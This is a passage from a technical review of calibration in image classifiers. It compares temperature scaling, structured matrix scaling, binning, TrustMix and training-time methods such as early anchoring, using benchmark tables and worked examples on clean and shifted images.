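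The test images were harder than the validation images, and the six networks' accuracy on the test images was between 94.5% and 95.6%. Temperatures that suited the validation images therefore made the networks too confident on the test images. ECE still fell in eight of the nine runs, but cross-entropy rose in all nine, and the Brier score rose or stayed the same.

The same temperature can help on one set and hurt on the other, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.925 on every image and each other class 0.025. A temperature of 0.6 raises the predicted class to 0.993 and lowers each of the others to 0.0024.

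| Images | Accuracy | Cross-entropy before scaling | Cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 99% | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Test | 95% | 0.259 | 0.308 |

Scaling reduces the loss by only 0.07 on a correctly classified image and adds 2.3 on a wrong one, so the average loss falls when 1% of the images are wrong but rises when 5% are. ECE would also rise on the simplified test set, from 0.025 to 0.043. In the real runs ECE usually fell, because confidence varied between images and many runs had started with confidence further below their accuracy.

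The validation images came from the same folder as the training images, while the test images came from a different mix of sources. Even so, the test set was probably too easy, because Asare found that 36% of its images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. On the 773 test images with no duplicate and no patient known to be shared with the training folder, the six networks were only 90.3% to 91.7% accurate, so they were probably more overconfident after scaling on those images.

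Asare did not find the advantage for convolutional networks that Hekler and colleagues found. No pair of the six networks differed significantly in accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons, and the confidence intervals for ECE after scaling overlapped. Training settings also affected calibration. Two runs of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with larger images differed only in batch size and pixel normalization, but the raw ECE was 0.059 in one and 0.035 in the other. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst of the six architectures.

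Averaging the scaled probabilities of all six networks gave an ECE of 0.019 and a cross-entropy of 0.207, both lower than for any single network before or after scaling. The average is less confident wherever the networks disagree, which offsets some of the excessive sharpening.

Asare also tested the networks on 1,675 brain scans from a separate collection, after removing duplicates of the original images. ViT-L/16 was 95.0% accurate there and MedSigLIP 77.6%, although the two had been almost equally accurate on the original test set. MedSigLIP's temperature of 0.578 came from validation images on which it was 99.4% accurate. It would stay calibrated on the new scans only if its average confidence fell by more than 20 percentage points.

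## What recalibration can repair without changing accuracy, and where it fails

Fitting a single temperature removed most of the calibration error in many of the networks described so far. It worked less well on Asare's brain scans, where temperatures that suited the easy validation images made the networks too confident on harder ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of other recalibration methods but usually compared them on only a few networks. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues tested them on 1,791 pairs of a trained model and a dataset.

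Most of these experiments use tabular data. The vision part has 20 experiments with more than two classes, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, birds, skin lesions and retinal scans. It also has 13 two-class experiments and eight with ImageNet networks.

### Measuring the improvement

ECE is a poor guide to recalibration methods, since giving every prediction the same confidence can beat all of them. CalArena instead measures how much a method lowers a proper scoring rule on the test images:

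$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(X_i), Y_i\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(g(f(X_i)), Y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the network's list of probabilities for image $i$, $g$ is the recalibration method and $\ell$ is usually the Brier score. A positive value means an improvement.

Recalibration cannot lower refinement error, because $g$ uses only the network's outputs and cannot add information about the true class. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from better calibration, and a method that loses information gets a worse score.

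For Model B from the first section, correcting each of its two confidence levels separately brings ECE to zero and lowers mean squared error by 0.020. Replacing both levels with 0.78, the model's overall accuracy, also brings ECE to zero but raises mean squared error by 0.002.

Berta and colleagues summarize their experiments with a win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beats, averaged over experiments. The competitors include the uncorrected network.

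### The scaling methods

The most successful methods in the vision experiments all extend temperature scaling. They start from the logarithms of the network's probabilities, $z_k = \log p_k$, so they work even when a model's owner doesn't release its logits.

| Method | New probabilities | Numbers to fit for $K$ classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax of $z_k/T$ | 1 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | $w_1$ × temperature-scaled + $w_2$ × original + $w_3/K$ | 3 |
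| Vector scaling | softmax of $a_k z_k + b_k$ | $2K$ |
| Matrix scaling | softmax of $Wz + b$ | $K(K+1)$ |

In ensemble temperature scaling, the three weights are at least zero and add up to one. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it leaves every predicted label unchanged, while vector and matrix scaling can change them.

Structured vector scaling and structured matrix scaling use the same formulas as their ordinary versions but add penalties that discourage overfitting. The matrix version has separate penalties for the offsets $b$, the diagonal of $W$ and the rest of $W$. The strength of each penalty depends on the number of classes and images available for fitting.

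Each of these methods takes the logarithms of the network's probabilities on labelled images from outside the training set and finds the parameters that minimise cross-entropy plus any penalties. It then uses those parameters to correct the probabilities for new images.

When there are many classes, vector scaling works worse on raw logits than on log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change its original probabilities, but it can change the recalibrated ones, because vector scaling multiplies the constant by a different number for each class. On ImageNet, vector scaling fitted to raw logits never improved on the uncorrected network. Converting the logits to log-probabilities, by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials from each one, fixes the problem.

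### Results on 20 vision experiments

The table shows average improvements over the 20 experiments, so a negative number means the method made things worse. ECE and accuracy are in percentage points. "Per class" methods adjust each class separately.

| Method | Brier score | Cross-entropy | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.577 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.492 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
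| Structured vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.565 | 8.84 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling, per class | 0.045 | 0.544 | 8.21 | 0.40 |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 0.042 | −0.122 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.537 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.539 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass, per class | −0.051 | −0.166 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −7.628 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

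Structured matrix scaling had a win rate of nearly 0.95, compared with less than 0.2 for the uncorrected networks. Ordinary matrix scaling fits the same number of parameters but ranked last of the 20 entries by Brier score, so the penalties used in structured matrix scaling matter far more than the number of parameters.

Temperature scaling ranked eighth by average improvement in Brier score. Its improvement was 79% as large as that of structured matrix scaling by that measure, but 97% as large in ECE, so someone who needs only the confidence of the predicted label would gain little from the more complicated method.

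Structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy by 0.83 points. Recalibration can do this without adding information about the images, because it can change which class gets the highest probability. Suppose a network gives "cat" 0.52 and "dog" 0.48 on a group of images, 60% of which show dogs. It labels them all cats and is right 40% of the time. Correcting the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.60 changes the label to "dog" and raises accuracy to 60%, but the outputs still don't show which images in the group are dogs. A hospital that has already had a classifier's labels approved may prefer a method that can't change them.

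For two-class problems such as benign or malignant, Platt scaling had the highest win rate, above 0.8. It multiplies $\log(p/(1-p))$ by one fitted number and adds another. The added number lets it correct a bias towards one class, which temperature scaling cannot do. The evidence is thin, coming from only 13 experiments on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

Berta and colleagues developed the two structured methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable. They also ran every method with fixed settings, and tuning might improve some of them.

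### Why binning loses information

Histogram binning and isotonic regression both replace a range of probabilities with one value. If two images have probabilities of 0.81 and 0.89 for a class and fall in the same bin, both might get 0.84. A smooth increasing curve can correct the average probability and still keep the two values different.

Binning also has an unfair advantage when researchers judge it by binned ECE. Across the 20 vision experiments, equal-mass histogram binning lowered ECE by 6.69 points but reduced the number of correct predictions by more than a tenth.

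Berta and colleagues support the case for smoothness by comparing isotonic regression with a version that draws straight lines between the centres of its steps. The smoother version gave larger average Brier improvements on all four tabular benchmarks and did less damage on ImageNet. On the 20 vision experiments, though, the stepped version was slightly ahead, at 0.0416 against 0.0408. Smooth curves have a clear advantage over histograms, but a less consistent one over isotonic regression for images.

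### One class at a time with 1,000 classes

The ranking changes on ImageNet. Matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, so Berta and colleagues left out every version of it. They also left out the slower per-class methods, which would need 1,000 separate fits for each network.

| Method | Brier score | Cross-entropy | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0042 | 0.026 | 3.84 | 0 |
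| Structured vector scaling | 0.0033 | 0.041 | 3.21 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0032 | 0.040 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Platt scaling, per class | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 2.89 | −0.23 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0000 | −0.043 | 2.67 | −0.11 |
| Isotonic regression, per class | −0.0146 | −4.616 | 0.80 | −1.01 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass, per class | −0.6506 | −3.056 | 2.84 | −73.73 |

Ensemble temperature scaling achieved a better Brier score than nearly every competing method on nearly every network, but ordinary temperature scaling improved cross-entropy more. All the improvements in Brier score were small, and choosing among the top three methods matters less than avoiding the worst ones.

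A calibration set of 5,000 ImageNet images contains only about five positive examples for each class, too few for per-class methods to fit reliable curves. These methods must then divide the 1,000 adjusted probabilities by their sum, in which small errors add up. If a method correctly gives the true class 0.9 but overestimates each of the other 999 classes by 0.0005, the sum is 1.4995 and the 0.9 shrinks to 0.60. With ten classes, the same errors would lower it only to 0.896.

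Equal-mass histogram binning collapsed because each bin held far more images than any one class. Berta and colleagues used ten bins, so the top bin for "goldfish" contains the tenth of all images with the highest goldfish probabilities. Only one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish, so at most about 1% of the images in that bin do. Even the clearest goldfish picture therefore gets a goldfish probability of about 0.01. An average image falls in the top bin of 100 classes, which leaves many of those classes almost tied. Accuracy fell by 73.73 points, but ECE improved because confidence collapsed too.

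In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler and colleagues found a different ranking on ImageNet, where isotonic regression and a smooth spline curve beat both kinds of temperature scaling for all six networks. But they used a version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy, and they compared the methods mainly by ECE. On their four medical datasets, the two temperature methods were the most reliable. Recalibration of any kind helped less on the breast, chest and retinal images than on the skin images.

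### When a temperature fitted on clean images does harm

All these results depend on the assumption that new images resemble those used for fitting. Hekler and colleagues fitted each method on ordinary ImageNet images and tested it on the damaged images of ImageNet-C. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, the highest level. Every other recalibration method they tried also made EVA's calibration worse at these levels.

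EVA is underconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence. The network is much less underconfident on damaged images, so the same temperature makes it overconfident there.

Suppose a two-class network is 86% accurate on clean images with a confidence of 0.77. A temperature of 0.67 raises the confidence to 0.86 and removes the calibration error. On badly damaged images, the network is 60% accurate and its confidence is already 0.60. The same temperature raises that confidence to 0.65 and creates a calibration error of five percentage points.

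Recalibration can do harm even when the changes in the data are mild. After recalibration, EVA's ECE also rose on ImageNet-V2. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt a great deal on ImageNet-V2 but worsened its calibration on the much harder ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT became better calibrated on both datasets, though the improvement was smaller on ImageNet-A.

More flexible methods also lost their advantage as the damage increased. At severity 5, both temperature methods gave ViT a lower ECE than isotonic regression or splines. A flexible curve can fit details of the clean images that don't apply to damaged ones.

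Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and EVA still had lower ECE than older networks after recalibration, even under severe shifts, so these failures don't make the newer networks worse choices for damaged images. They recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, which is reasonable for mild shifts, but someone who expects images as hard as those in ImageNet-A might do better to use ConvNeXt without recalibrating it.

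### TrustMix

A single temperature treats a clean photograph and a ruined one alike. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a correction that depends on how unusual an image is. They leave the network unchanged and measure how far its internal features for the image, $\Phi(x)$, lie from the training average:

$$D(x) = (\Phi(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\Phi(x)-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training features, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which accounts for some features varying more than others. In deep networks, the method averages this distance over several layers. A very small neural network then turns the distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1, which can only fall as the distance grows.

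TrustMix computes new logits as a weighted average of the network's rescaled logits and a fallback, which is the average of the network's logits over the training images. It also estimates how uncertain each logit is and divides the logit by a number that grows with this uncertainty. The division works somewhat like a temperature that varies from image to image.

TrustMix minimises cross-entropy on ordinary validation images and needs no damaged images for fitting. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual validation images, results on shifted data were usually much worse than when they removed the same number at random.

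The table compares TrustMix with several other methods, including an order-preserving network, which reshapes the logits flexibly without changing their order. It shows ECE on clean images and on images with the most severe corruption.

| Network and dataset | Images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Order-preserving network | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 0.114 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
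| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Clean | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Corrupted | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Clean | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Corrupted | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.088 | 0.069 |

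Temperature scaling helped both CIFAR-100 networks on corrupted images but more than tripled the ECE of both ImageNet networks. This is the same pattern as in EVA and suggests that the two ImageNet networks were underconfident on clean images.

TrustMix avoided most of that harm. On ResNet-152, though, its ECE on corrupted images was 0.069, against 0.040 with no correction, and its cross-entropy was also higher, at 3.67 against 3.49. The ECE result contradicts Ziomek and colleagues' claim that TrustMix had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, or was statistically tied for it, in every case.

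On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix's advantage over temperature scaling is small compared with the variation across three runs, and an ECE of 0.17 or 0.19 is still very high. TrustMix is therefore most useful for a network that needs sharper confidence on clean images and will also process corrupted ones.

The order-preserving network did best on clean images in all four cases and never changed a predicted label. CalArena omits it because it was too slow to run on the whole benchmark, so that ranking may be missing the best label-preserving method for clean images.

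### Changing the training instead

Another option is to prevent miscalibration during training. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each image by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss falls to a quarter of its usual value when $p_y = 0.5$ and to a hundredth when $p_y = 0.9$. Raising the network's confidence on images it already classifies well therefore reduces the loss very little.

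Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, make use of the fact that networks are often best calibrated early in training. They save a copy of the network at an early epoch, which was epoch 60 of 200 for most networks on CIFAR. The final network then learns from the true labels and from two sets of probabilities based on the early copy. The first set is the copy's own predictions, $p^{\text{early}}$. The second, $q$, depends on how similar the copy's features for an image are to the average features of each class. The loss is

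$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current probabilities $p$ are from each target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0.1 and 0.3.

This loss has the same minimum as cross-entropy with the blended target $(y + \alpha p^{\text{early}} + \beta q)/(1+\alpha+\beta)$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2. If the early copy and the feature comparison both give the true class a probability of 0.6, the target for that class is 0.886. If both give it 0.99, the target is 0.997. The method therefore resembles label smoothing, but it lowers the target more for images that were hard for the early copy.

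Xie and colleagues compared it with other training methods on a ResNet-50. CSAM is a version of the SAM optimizer, and all figures in the table are percentages.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.75 | 9.19 | 64.45 | 5.54 |
| Focal loss | 75.88 | 1.77 | 62.94 | 1.57 |
| CSAM | 78.82 | 1.40 | 66.54 | 6.10 |
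| Early anchoring | 77.66 | 1.28 | 65.31 | 1.38 |

Focal loss cut ECE sharply on both datasets but lowered accuracy by about one point. Early anchoring had the lowest ECE on both and was more accurate than ordinary training. CSAM was the most accurate, though its calibration was good only on CIFAR-100. The choice of early copy matters a lot, since using a later and more accurate copy raised ECE on CIFAR-100 to 6.24%.

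Kalampalikis and colleagues train the final layer more slowly than the rest of the network. They also tried adding a temperature or a matrix and training the added part slowly instead. All the versions performed about equally well, so the slower learning rate probably matters more than the form of the correction.

### Do the gains survive temperature scaling?

An ECE of 1.28% is much lower than 9.19%, but temperature scaling could also have lowered the second figure without retraining. Xie and colleagues did not include it among the competing methods, although they had enough data to fit a temperature. They set aside 5,000 CIFAR images for validation and used validation images to choose the early epoch.

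The earlier results for mixup and label smoothing give reason for doubt, since neither had a consistent advantage after temperature scaling.

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared their joint training method with recalibration after training. Joint training generally matched or beat recalibration, and most other differences were within the variation between runs, but matrix scaling on CIFAR-10 worked better when fitted afterwards on separate images. Joint training had its clearest advantage over temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, but accuracy also rose there, so the gain may not come mainly from calibration.

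The closest available comparison of early anchoring with recalibration uses two very similar Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, one by Xie's group and the other by Ziomek's. Their raw ECEs were 5.4% and 6.3%. Early anchoring lowered the first to 1.7%, while temperature scaling lowered the second only to 4.1%, so training with early anchoring might well beat temperature scaling on this architecture. But the order-preserving network reached 1.2% without any retraining. Early anchoring also raised accuracy from 79.64% to 80.95%, which no label-preserving recalibration can do.
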